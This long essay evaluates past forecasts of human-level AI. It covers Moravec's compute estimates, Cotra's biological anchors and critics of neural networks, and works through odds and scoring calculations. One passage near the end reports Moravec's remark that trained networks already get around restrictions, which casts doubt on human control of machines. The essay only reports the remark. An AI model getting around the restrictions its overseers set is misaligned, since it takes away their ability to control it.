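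Good, by contrast, moved his date to 1994 before his original range had even begun, so the passing of time alone could not explain the change. He had either learned something about how hard the problem was or realised that his range was too narrow. In either case, the new date fell after the old range ended, which suggests that he had been overconfident in 1959. Changing his mind was still sensible, and 1994 was less wrong than 1979.

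Revision counts as learning if the forecaster can point to new evidence and the later forecasts score better than the earlier ones on the same question. A public record makes both easy to check. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published such a record in January 2026 after news articles misreported how its views had changed. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists the group's old and new forecasts, with links to the sources for most of them. That November, the group moved its dates much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* explains that this was partly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. The change can't be scored yet, but readers can check what the group believed and when.

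### If history ran only once

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, teased Minsky and McCarthy about their optimism in a 1961 discussion. People could enjoy many different futures in advance, he said, but "when the future comes there is going to be just one future". This points to a serious objection to grading any long-range forecast, because which future happens depends partly on luck. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained their network on graphics cards that existed because people liked video games. If people had been less interested in games, the breakthrough might have come ten years later, and a different forecaster, whose reasoning was no better or worse, would have looked wise.

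One outcome gives some evidence of a forecaster's skill but cannot settle the question. In the earlier example, a single hit multiplied the odds of skill by 4.3. Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging how much a forecast depended on chance by changing some detail of history that the forecaster's argument leaves out and asking whether the forecast would still hold. They think steady growth in computing power would survive most such changes, as long as there was a market economy and no major catastrophe. Because the test relies on people's opinions about histories that never happened, it cannot replace a score.

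A better reply is that forecasters usually make many smaller claims on the way to the large one. Suppose that skilled forecasters get 60% of such claims right and unskilled ones get 40%. Each hit multiplies the odds of skill by 1.5, and each miss divides them by 1.5. Someone with 12 hits and 8 misses has multiplied the odds by

1.5¹² / 1.5⁸ = 1.5⁴ = 5.1

Twenty modest claims can therefore give a grader slightly more evidence than one correct forecast of the date of human-level AI. Forty claims with the same success rate would multiply the odds by about 26.

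The smaller claims have to be reasonably independent and similar in kind to the large one. Kurzweil's many forecasts about the price and speed of computers mostly test the same trend, so they are weak evidence of whether he can predict what computers will do. Forecasts about a mixture of abilities are more informative. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates AI researchers gave for dozens of tasks with what happened. The researchers expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, which was too early. They also expected machines to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert in 2026, but the article dates this to 2022. A consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism would not explain both errors.

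Simon and Newell's four claims for 1967 would have been useful in this way. Each miss divides the odds of skill by 1.5, so after four misses a grader could have cut those odds to about a fifth at the end of that year. That was thirteen years before Simon's date for machines that could do any work. The true reduction should be smaller, because all four claims relied on the belief that symbolic programs would keep improving quickly.

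## Scoring the reasons separately from the date

Anyone who dates human-level AI from the growth of computing power makes several smaller claims along the way, and a grader can check most of them before the date arrives. A compute-based forecast has five parts:

- the price trend: how fast compute becomes cheaper
- the requirement: how much compute human-level AI needs
- the conversion assumption: once there is enough compute, people will turn it into intelligence, perhaps after a delay
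- the method: the kind of program that will do this
- the date that follows from the rest.

The date is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a fixed sum of money buys C operations per second today, that this amount grows by a factor of g each year, and that human-level AI requires N. The number of years until the money buys enough is

T = ln(N / C) / ln(g)

A forecaster can get the right date from the wrong inputs. Someone who thinks that AI needs 1,024 times today's compute and that compute doubles every year will expect AI in ten years. If AI actually needs only 32 times as much, but compute doubles every two years, it will still arrive in ten years because the two errors cancel.

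Mistakes about N usually throw the date off less than mistakes about g. If compute doubles every year and the requirement turns out to be ten times higher than expected, the date slips by 3.3 years, however long the original wait was. But if compute doubles every two years instead of every year, the whole wait doubles, so a ten-year forecast is out by ten years and a thirty-year forecast by thirty.

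### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec's work on robots led him to this kind of forecast. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, he worked on a cart with a camera that rolled forward a metre and then stopped for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed the picture, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview with him. He concluded that AI lacked computing power. His supervisor, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

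Bostrom's lower figure for the brain's computing power came from Moravec, who had compared robot vision programs with the retina, a well-understood layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the calculation in steps. The retina sends its output along about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. It handles about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina takes

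1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

He put the brain's volume at about 100,000 times the retina's, which gives

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he had arrived at 10¹³ by scaling up by the number of nerve cells. He later switched to volume because brain cells tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The cell counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10¹², so he must have used other counts in the book or adjusted the result.

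The volume method has problems too. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. With that area and his thickness, the brain would be only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and the requirement would fall to about 3 × 10¹². If compute doubles every year, an error this large moves the date by only about five years.

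He also compared his estimate for the brain with a chess computer. He estimated that Deep Blue, when it beat Kasparov, was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. But he had no independent evidence for that efficiency. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one in three hundred would have sounded just as plausible.

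### How his dates moved

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how Moravec's expectations changed over thirty years. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs 10¹² operations per second, by comparing its switching with computer circuits. The price of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings could connect a million of the new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

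| Written | Compute thought necessary | Kind of computer | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Built by an Apollo-scale project | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer, given as much effort as the weapons laboratories made | About 2000 |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 paper | 10¹⁴ | Home computer | Before 2030 |
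| 1999, *Robot* | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

A grader shouldn't mark the first two forecasts as failures, because each depended on an effort that nobody made. The hardware in the second forecast did appear in December 1996, when a machine at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, became the first to reach 10¹² operations per second. By then Moravec had raised his requirement tenfold.

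He raised the requirement tenfold again in the 1990s, yet his date stayed at about 2030. The higher requirement alone would have added three to five years, but he had also found that computing costs were falling faster than before, which took about as many years off. Because the two changes happened to offset each other, the repeated date doesn't confirm his earlier forecast.

Moravec allowed some time for intelligence to follow the hardware. According to the headline of a 1995 interview in Elon University's collection of old predictions, robots would be as smart as people by 2040.

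### Checking the hardware against real prices

The supercomputer half of the 1988 forecast came true early. By 2004 Virginia Tech had built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million, and it ran at over 10¹³ operations per second.

The personal computer arrived 13 years before 2030, the date he expected. In March 2017 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, with a peak speed of 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per second for $699. In *Mind Children* he had projected that the price would fall from $10 million to $1,000 over about twenty years, which meant halving every 18 months. It fell from $6 million to $699 in about 13 years, halving about once a year. This comparison slightly favors the card, since the $6 million machine was a complete computer with a measured speed.

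In 2004 Moravec recalled predicting that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. His book said $1,000 and 2030. Both forecasts succeeded, but the price he remembered was ten times higher, which made the forecast easier to meet, so a grader should use the book.

The 1998 forecast was for 10¹⁴ instructions per second in cheap machines during the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in January 2025, has a peak speed of 1.05 × 10¹⁴ and a list price of $1,999, which is roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. It needs a host computer, and it reaches its peak only on work that splits into thousands of similar calculations. Neural networks are work of that kind, so it seems fair to count this part of the forecast as right.

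But Moravec also thought a humanlike machine would need 10¹⁴ bytes of memory, fast enough for the computer to go through it all in about a second. The RTX 5090 has 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bytes, about 3,000 times less. Hard disks of the right size are affordable but far too slow. So the hardware forecast, read literally, is only half fulfilled. The memory requirement may be too high, since GPT-3's 175 billion weights fit into about 350 gigabytes, nearly 300 times less than Moravec wanted.

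Given Albright's finding about computing forecasts, Moravec earns limited credit for getting speed right, but he deserves some for trusting the trend. Articles in 1996 had warned that progress in electronics might end within a decade, and he pointed out that engineers had issued similar warnings in the mid-1970s. His reasons were weaker than his conclusion. He expected chips to include a growing number of quantum-interference components after about ten years, but the graphics cards of the 2020s still use ordinary transistors.

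### Did he predict 2010, 2028 or 2030?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a fictional Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010, when supercomputers reach 10¹³ operations per second. Yudkowsky praises the real Moravec's hardware forecast and says supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. That date is too late, because several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ by the early 2000s. The record in 2008 was about 10¹⁵.

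Yudkowsky argues that the forecast was worthless even with the right hardware date. When AI arrives depends on how much compute exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first of these. Evolution may have needed 10¹³ operations per second to produce a human mind, but engineers working differently could need far more or far less. Yudkowsky adds that if matching a brain's compute were enough to match its abilities, the supercomputers of 1988 should already have been able to see and move as well as spiders.

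Several people replied that he had misread the book. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, traced the 2010 date to the sentence about the two computers, one costing $10 million and the other $1,000. He thought the surrounding text suggested that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, passed on another reader's claim that the book predicts human equivalence in 40 years, or by 2028, on page 68. He then skimmed the book himself and found that the 40 years referred to the power of a personal computer, and that the book predicted machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

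Gwern Branwen, the essayist who praised Legg's forecasts, defended Moravec on the basis of the 1998 paper. He read it only as a forecast of cheap hardware in the 2020s. On his reading, serious research could begin only once the hardware existed, and the paper did not estimate how long that research would take. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have improved his 1988 argument after seeing ten more years pass.

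That is a fair warning against grading a book by a later paper, but it does not justify the 2010 reading, because the book gave that date for a supercomputer. In the 1998 paper, Moravec also gave a reason to ignore supercomputers. He thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available for less, so AI would have to wait for cheap computers.

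Branwen's reading is slightly too generous. Moravec introduced his 2004 account as a history of when he expected human-level robotic intelligence, but almost all the dates he gave were for hardware. He evidently thought intelligence would follow cheap hardware fairly closely. The 1988 book is therefore best read as predicting cheap hardware by 2030 and machines overtaking people sometime between the late 2020s and the late 2030s.

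The choice matters because a forecast of 2010 has already missed by at least 16 years, while forecasts of 2028 and 2038 are still open. Unlike Legg, Moravec attached no probabilities to his dates, so a grader cannot apply a proper scoring rule to them.

### Hand-built modules and Hinton's networks

In July 2026 *New York* magazine published a long profile of Moravec by the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans, who had persuaded him to give an interview after many years of silence. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that when asked whether his 1988 prediction still held, Moravec said things were more or less on track and would not take much longer.

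But he had been wrong about the method. He had expected an advanced AI to contain hand-designed modules, each for a particular ability. Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural networks at the same university in the 1980s, a few metres from Moravec's office, and Moravec considered them a dead end. He told Kagan-Kans that nobody would have expected Hinton's silly ideas to pass the Turing test overnight. In Huxiu's account, he compared neural networks to a cargo cult, in which people build a control tower and aeroplanes out of bamboo, hoping to bring real aeroplanes. Hinton was copying the look of a brain that nobody understood, and Moravec saw no reason to expect the copy to behave like the original.

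His reasoning was sensible, but people had used much the same argument against Moravec's own belief that enough compute would produce intelligence without a theory of it. He also told the interviewer that sometimes you get lucky.

Moravec's views had changed somewhat by his 1998 paper. He wrote that programs that learn can adjust large numbers of parameters better than "overburdened programmers" can, and that robot programs already got most of their content from examples. His evidence included software for reading print, which at first used hand-made detectors for parts of letters and eventually learned everything from data. He also expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, to process the training data and produce settings that could be copied into any number of machines. Companies now train and distribute AI models in much the same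 way.

Moravec earns credit for predicting in 1998 that learning would replace much of the programming, but not for identifying neural networks as the method. His main example of speech recognition used statistical tables. He believed in scaling but was not a connectionist, so his forecast is poor evidence that connectionists foresaw the present.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's forecast went wrong at a different step. In 2020 Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a report on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like Moravec, she started from biology, but she estimated the compute needed to train a system rather than to run one. Some of her estimates, or anchors, were for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Another was for all the computation done by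 animal brains over evolution. She weighted and combined the anchors.

She then forecast how fast available compute would grow. Companies could spend more on training, hardware could become cheaper, and better algorithms could get more out of the same hardware. Effective compute is the product of these three factors. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). He thinks the report was right about nearly everything difficult, including the importance of scaling, but that its date is no longer plausible. He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared a later version of the model with measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices. But she left out the growing length of training runs and expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each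 year, while the measured rate was 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold each year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

Cotra had warned readers about this input. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. By 2019 researchers could match its accuracy with 44 times less compute, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months. That is an improvement of

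2^(12/16) = 1.68 times a year

Cotra used a slower rate because researchers had been able to aim directly at the ImageNet test, whereas nobody yet had a transformative model to improve. She also thought that such a model might require progress on several separate problems, including vision, language and movement. She said that many readers would want to change this judgement, some in the opposite direction.

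Later research showed that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy goal by 2019, and algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do. Christiano had described a similar pattern in chess when replying to Yudkowsky. A modern program could win the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used, while modern hardware would cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. But better software mattered more for reaching the 2015 level of play, because no practical amount of compute would have brought the old programs up to it.

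### How far one input moves the date

The figures in Alexander's review are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose that effective compute grows at a constant rate and that Cotra's median was 2053, a wait of 33 years. If algorithms had improved threefold each year instead of 1.3-fold, effective compute would have grown by

3.6 / 1.3 × 3.0 = 8.3 times a year

The distance to cover stays the same, so the new wait is

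33 × ln 3.6 / ln 8.3 = 20 years

and the median moves from 2053 to 2040. The table repeats the calculation for other corrections.

| Correction | Yearly growth in effective compute | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 times | 2053 |
| Algorithms improve at the rate in the AlexNet study | 4.7 times | 2047 |
| Spending, prices and length of training runs as measured | 4.7 times | 2047 |
| Algorithms improve as measured | 8.3 times | 2040 |
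| Everything as measured | 10.7 times | 2038 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the 15-year difference between the first row and the last. Correcting it removes 13 years if the grader does it first and nearly 10 if the grader does it last. Cotra's decision to slow the rate in her source accounts for about six years of this error. The rest came from the source, which had measured an easy task.

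The true effect was probably larger, because growth in Cotra's report slows as spending on AI reaches the limits of the economy. Alexander estimates that AGI is about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute away. Growth of 8.3-fold a year would cover that in 13 years, by 2033, before any slowdown had much effect. On that assumption, one input moved the median by about twenty years.

Crox's own recalculation used Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Its median was 2043 with the old inputs and 2030 with the new ones. The simple formula gives 2032, so leaving out the details does not distort the result much.

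The formula also explains why Cotra's strangest assumptions had so little effect on the forecast. At the measured rate of growth, an anchor ten times too high delays the predicted date by about one year. Critics spent a lot of effort on the evolution anchor, but Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a network like the human brain that can handle tasks lasting hours or days, hardly changes the estimates. He cannot tell whether this shows averaging worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

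### Was the input at fault, or the method?

Yudkowsky blamed the method. He had argued against Cotra, as he had against Moravec, that no one can infer from biology how much compute engineers will need. He also expected a fundamentally new approach to make her calculation irrelevant. He reasoned that if neural networks were going to take until the 2050s, people would find something better first, so AI would arrive before her median either way.

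Alexander replies that no such approach has appeared and that effective compute has tracked progress well, but he still gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting an earlier date. That credit should be modest, because an argument with two routes to the same conclusion is harder to refute than an argument with only one. Yudkowsky looks right that Cotra's date was too late, but the new approach he expected has not been the reason.

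Crox's result supports the view that one bad number caused most of the error, since a sound method should give a sensible answer once the inputs are right. However, the only evidence that 2030 is sensible is that other people now forecast similar dates, and many of them use the same compute data. The event that would test the corrected model has not happened yet.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole report depended on Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. He added, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was also shaky, and this proved more important than his main objection. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found a fault in the method itself. Cotra had entered key quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as single values instead of ranges, which made the model too confident. It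 gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now typically expect. If she had let algorithmic progress vary between 1.3-fold and threefold a year, the median alone could have fallen anywhere from 2040 to 2053.

A less charitable explanation is social pressure. In 2020 most researchers would have found a forecast of AGI by 2030 eccentric, and a forecaster choosing an uncertain number may settle on one that produces a respectable date. Cotra's main adjustment made the date later, and according to Alexander her smaller errors all pointed the same way, which fits this explanation. But she gave technical reasons for the adjustment and invited readers to change it, and her belief in scaling was itself unfashionable. A grader cannot determine her motives but can usefully record which way each judgement call moved the date, because a forecaster whose choices nearly always push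 in one direction probably has a preferred answer.

The fairest verdict is that both the input and the method failed, because the number was wrong and the model used it as if it were certain, which obscured how much depended on it. Cotra's frankness helped readers see which number to distrust. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

### How much credit each part earns

Averaging the score for the date with the scores for the reasons would hide both, which readers use for different purposes. Someone who planned around a forecast cares mostly about the date, but someone deciding whether to trust the same forecaster or argument again should look at the reasons, because errors that cancelled out once may not do so next time.

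Each part should also earn credit according to how many informed people disagreed with it at the time. The table shows how this applies to both forecasters.

| Part | Moravec | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Price trend | Right about speed but too cautious; little credit, since the trend was well known | About right, including on spending |
| Requirement | Unconfirmed, and for running a system only | Unconfirmed, but for training, which proved the larger cost |
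| Conversion | Right that AI was short of compute; a lot of credit | Right about scaling, but far too low on algorithms |
| Method | Wrong in 1988, partly right in 1998 | Right: larger neural networks |
| Date | Still open | Still open, but much later than most current forecasts |

In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Branwen (2026) writes of Moravec's "vindication" and calls his forecast of 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000 "remarkably accurate". Moravec's date of 2030 was safe as a deadline but 13 years too late as an estimate of when the hardware would arrive. A forecaster whose date for human-level AI was 13 years too late would not get the same praise.

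Moravec has a much stronger claim to have been right about the conversion assumption. McCarthy thought a machine running at a million instructions per second would be enough for human-level AI, while Moravec thought it would take ten million times as much. No known method comes anywhere near human-level AI on McCarthy's machine. Moravec also attributed AI's slow progress to the compute available to a typical AI program, which had stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. He expected rapid progress once it began to grow. The 2012 ImageNet result, achieved on two graphics cards, is the kind of progress he expected.

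But compute was not the whole story. By Epoch AI's measurements, hardware and spending together multiplied compute by 3.6 each year, while better algorithms multiplied its value by 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied

ln 3.6 / ln 10.7 = 54%

of the growth, and algorithms supplied the other 46%. McCarthy had joked that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", and nearly half of recent progress has come from new ideas, though mostly in smaller pieces than he imagined.

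Even this division is disputed. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue, Carl Shulman, who had also questioned Legg's range, argued that hardware mattered more, partly because faster machines let researchers run more experiments and give an advantage to methods that use compute well. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether a chatbot like ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that rephrased what people typed, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu, also a researcher, suggested that more compute helps each algorithm within a certain range, after which returns diminish steeply, and that a better algorithm extends the range. This account seems the most reasonable. The compute Moravec foresaw would have had much less effect without backpropagation and the transformer, but researchers needed that compute to find out how well those algorithms worked.

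Two of his other errors largely cancelled. He estimated the compute needed to run a mind but left out the much larger amount needed to train one. He also assumed that AI would not arrive until $1,000 computers were powerful enough. A leading model of the mid-2020s took roughly 10²⁶ operations to train. To finish in 100 days, a company needed a machine that could do about 10¹⁹ operations per second, 100,000 times Moravec's estimate for running a mind. If compute per dollar doubles every year, leaving out training would make his date 17 years too early. But companies were willing to spend about a billion dollars on such a machine, a million times what he had allowed, which would make his date 20 years too late. The net error is only about three years.

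Moravec had the information to avoid the second mistake. He explained in his 1998 paper that a factory could train a program once and copy it into any number of robots. A company that can sell millions of copies has good reason to train the program on an expensive supercomputer, yet he dismissed that idea in the same paper as a waste of money. If he had corrected only this mistake, his forecast would have looked far worse, because he would have expected AI as soon as supercomputers reached 10¹⁴ operations per second, which happened around 2005.

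The robots have been slow to arrive. Huxiu reports that Moravec said his current robot vacuum cleaner is the first to do what he had expected of such machines in the 1980s. In 1998 he compared computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic, had reached chess and theorem proving, and would cover movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. He was right about theorem proving and the difficulty of physical work. But language models could converse fluently while robots still struggled to handle towels, and the models had learned from text, without the cameras and wheels he thought would drive progress.

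Moravec's mistake about the method also affected his view of how well people could control the machines. In 1988 he assumed that people would decide every detail of the machines' motives and program them in. Engineers instead train neural networks on data, and he told Kagan-Kans that the way these networks already get around restrictions suggests such control will not work very well. A reader who trusted *Mind Children* because its hardware forecast came true could easily have accepted its picture of obedient machines too.

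## Scoring the sceptics by the same rules

Moravec's low opinion of neural networks was also a forecast, and a poor one. More influential critics made similar forecasts, but they seldom gave dates, so collections of AI predictions mostly leave them out. This gives the critics an unfair advantage, because someone who said in 1965 that no network would ever translate a sentence isn't penalised for being wrong, as Good is for missing his deadline.

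The critics' claims come in four kinds, and each needs its own treatment:

- **A theorem about a given network.** A proof settles it, and later events cannot overturn it. It earns credit as mathematics but not as a forecast.
- **A conjecture about larger or different networks.** Events can refute it once somebody builds them.
- **A claim that something can never be done.** It can fail on any day but can never finally succeed, so any good score is provisional.
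- **A claim that something will not be done by a date.** A grader can score it when the date arrives, or earlier if the thing happens first.

Much of the unfairness, in both directions, comes from grading one kind of claim as if it were another.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied which patterns a perceptron can recognise at all. They proved that if each detector (Rosenblatt's "association unit") covers only a small patch of the picture, no perceptron can correctly tell, for every figure, whether the figure is in one piece. This holds whatever the perceptron's weights and however many detectors it has.

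The proof uses a long figure in two pieces. A certain change at its left end turns it into a single piece, and so does a certain change at its right end, but the two changes together leave it in two pieces again. Let s be the weighted sum of the detectors' outputs for the original figure, minus the threshold. Suppose the left change adds a to this sum and the right change adds b. No detector covers both ends, so both changes together add a + b. To be right about all four figures, the machine needs

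s ≤ 0, s + a > 0, s + b > 0 and s + a + b ≤ 0

The first and third conditions mean that b is positive. But then s + a + b is larger than s + a, which is above zero, so the last condition fails. For the same reason, a single threshold unit cannot detect whether exactly one of its two inputs is on, a task known as exclusive-or.

Nothing that happened after 1969 affects this theorem. It holds however the network is trained and however many detectors of the same kind it has. It doesn't apply to a network with an extra layer of adjustable units, which can combine information from both ends. Yuxi Liu's reading guide describes the mathematics as a theory of two-layered perceptrons, counting the detectors as a layer, and notes that it contains no empirical results.

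The book's other claims are less secure. Minsky and Papert reported that hundreds of projects had built machines that did well on very simple problems and much worse on harder ones, and that more size and running time usually helped little. This was an observation about 1960s machines. In the last chapter they gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending the machines to more layers was sterile, but they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this. They presented it as a conjecture, and backpropagation proved it wrong.

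After the revival had begun, Papert (1988) conceded in *One AI or Many?* that the book had misled readers by treating one-layer networks as the heart of connectionism. He also admitted to some hostility, since he and Minsky thought that networks were wasting research money. He still warned that networks "scale very badly", giving the example of a network with a middle layer that needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or. The new theories, he wrote, might rest on quicksand, because all the evidence came from toy problems.

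He was right that nobody had shown networks would work at a realistic size. His conjecture that they would scale badly is one of the sceptics' clearest failures, because language models later improved smoothly as compute grew by many orders of magnitude.

In a later interview, Minsky complained that connectionists had believed a false rumour, and that the limits of networks with many layers but no loops were "still there". He was partly right, because a network with a fixed number of layers can take only a fixed number of steps in sequence, which rules out some long calculations. Language models get around this limit by writing out their intermediate steps, which amounts to adding a loop.

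Many people nevertheless came to believe that the book had proved the whole approach hopeless. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this became the official interpretation because symbolic AI was establishing itself as an institution, with its own funding and authority. He also argues that researchers rewrote the history when networks revived in the late 1980s. Minsky and Papert never claimed to have proved the whole approach hopeless, so they should lose points for their conjectures but not for the supposed proof.

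### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about thought

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known philosophical case against connectionism. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thought is symbolic, because the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement. But a network of weighted connections could represent one thought and not the other. So a connectionist must either leave this feature of thought unexplained or build a network that works as a symbol system, which they argued would only show how a brain might implement symbols.

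This was an argument about how to explain the human mind, and it didn't forecast what machines would do. A network that handles both sentences doesn't refute it, because Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network must contain a symbol system. For the same reason, they can't claim credit when a network fails.

Their reasoning does suggest a weaker prediction, that trained networks will have trouble recombining familiar parts, and for a long time they did. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks that had learned "jump", and had learned to do other actions twice, almost always failed to "jump twice". In 2023 other researchers found that language models that could name Tom Cruise's mother often could not name her son when given her name. But those models also handled many new sentences correctly, so the prediction identified a real weakness but was a poor guide to how much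 it would hold networks back.

### Dreyfus on rules and on networks

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, attacked AI in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. Most of his criticisms applied to symbolic programs. Armstrong and colleagues find them remarkably prescient for an outsider. He expected the optimism of the time to fade, and he saw that ambiguity, context and unconscious recognition would cause serious trouble. He was right about the programs of the next two decades, and his critique also fits fairly well with connectionism, because networks learn things that people cannot put into rules.

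However, Dreyfus also suggested that computers might be near the boundary of what they could do and that, in the long run, intelligence would need "non-digital automata". Today's networks run on digital computers and handle ambiguous language fluently, so that claim has failed. Armstrong and colleagues also credit him with seeing that decent chess programs were a long way off. That depends on what "decent" means, because an MIT program beat Dreyfus in 1967. He later said he had never called AI impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues give this no weight, because his 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit.

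He eventually made a forecast about networks in 1988, writing with his brother Stuart. They welcomed the return of networks but doubted that one could generalise as people do unless it shared much of the brain's structure, along with human needs and a humanlike body. Language models have none of these, yet they generalise well enough that the conjecture looks wrong for language, though it remains open for physical skills.

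### Brooks and Yudkowsky on the enthusiasm for networks

In his March 1988 column, Brooks treated neural networks as the latest in a series of fashions, after factory robots and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists). He noted that entrepreneurs were already writing business plans, even though networks had rarely done anything outside a computer simulation. This was a sound short-range warning, since the commercial excitement had faded by the mid-1990s.

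Brooks's longer-range view was that intelligence had no single key and that researchers would have to unlock many separate processes one by one. He hedged this with "maybe it will happen someday, but I rather doubt it". His view looks much worse now, but it hasn't quite failed. One family of networks does far more than he expected from any one idea, though it has had much less success with physical work, his own subject.

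A statement about the present can look like a failed forecast years later. Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That was true at the time, and he did not say how long it would stay true. But he used it to argue that general AI was much further away than many pundits thought, so a grader can fairly note that this gap closed within a few years.

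Yudkowsky's doubts are harder to score. In essays from 2007 and 2008, he made fun of outsiders who kept presenting neural networks as a revolutionary idea after three decades without general intelligence. He wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembles a brain about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim", and that nobody had reason to expect intelligence from a network merely because brains are also parallel and complicated. He was right that this resemblance alone was no reason to expect intelligence. But he also clearly encouraged readers to expect little from this research, and he was wrong about that.

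His defenders correctly say that researchers still had to find better designs to get from the networks of 2007 to modern AI. But the dispute was over which research had a future, and nobody was claiming that existing networks were already intelligent. A grader also cannot give credit for a forecast that nobody wrote down, even if he kept quiet about the promise of networks because he thought them dangerous, as some defenders suggest he might have.

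A book chapter he published in 2008 deserves more weight. In it he described neural networks as opaque, counted them among the techniques that had become more powerful over decades, and worried that people might end up with powerful, mature methods that could not be made safe. He would have had no reason to worry about this if he had been certain that networks would fail. He should lose some credit for his judgement of a research programme, but he gave neither a date nor a probability, so he has no failed forecast in the strict sense.

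### Why "not by this date" is easy until it isn't

Most new technologies don't arrive in any given year, so a person who keeps saying "not yet" will usually be right. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He also predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027, but remarked that few people would publicly disagree. Such a prediction can therefore score only slightly better than a baseline of other people's forecasts.

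A small calculation shows how quickly a lead built this way can disappear. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance every year and another gives it 5%, and it happens in the twentieth year. After 19 years their total logarithmic scores are

19 × ln 0.99 = −0.19 and 19 × ln 0.95 = −0.97

so the more sceptical forecaster is well ahead. The twentieth year adds ln 0.01 to the first score and ln 0.05 to the second, which brings them to −4.80 and −3.97. The sceptic has lost in one year a lead that took 19 years to build, and still has a hit rate of 95%.

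Forecasts also tend to fail together. Suppose someone predicts that ten abilities will not arrive by 2030, and each forecast has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the forecasts are independent, the chance that five or more fail is only 0.16%. If all ten depend on one belief, such as that every language task needs its own method, there is a 10% chance that they all fail together. GPT-3 caused this kind of failure in 2020, when a single network performed several such tasks.

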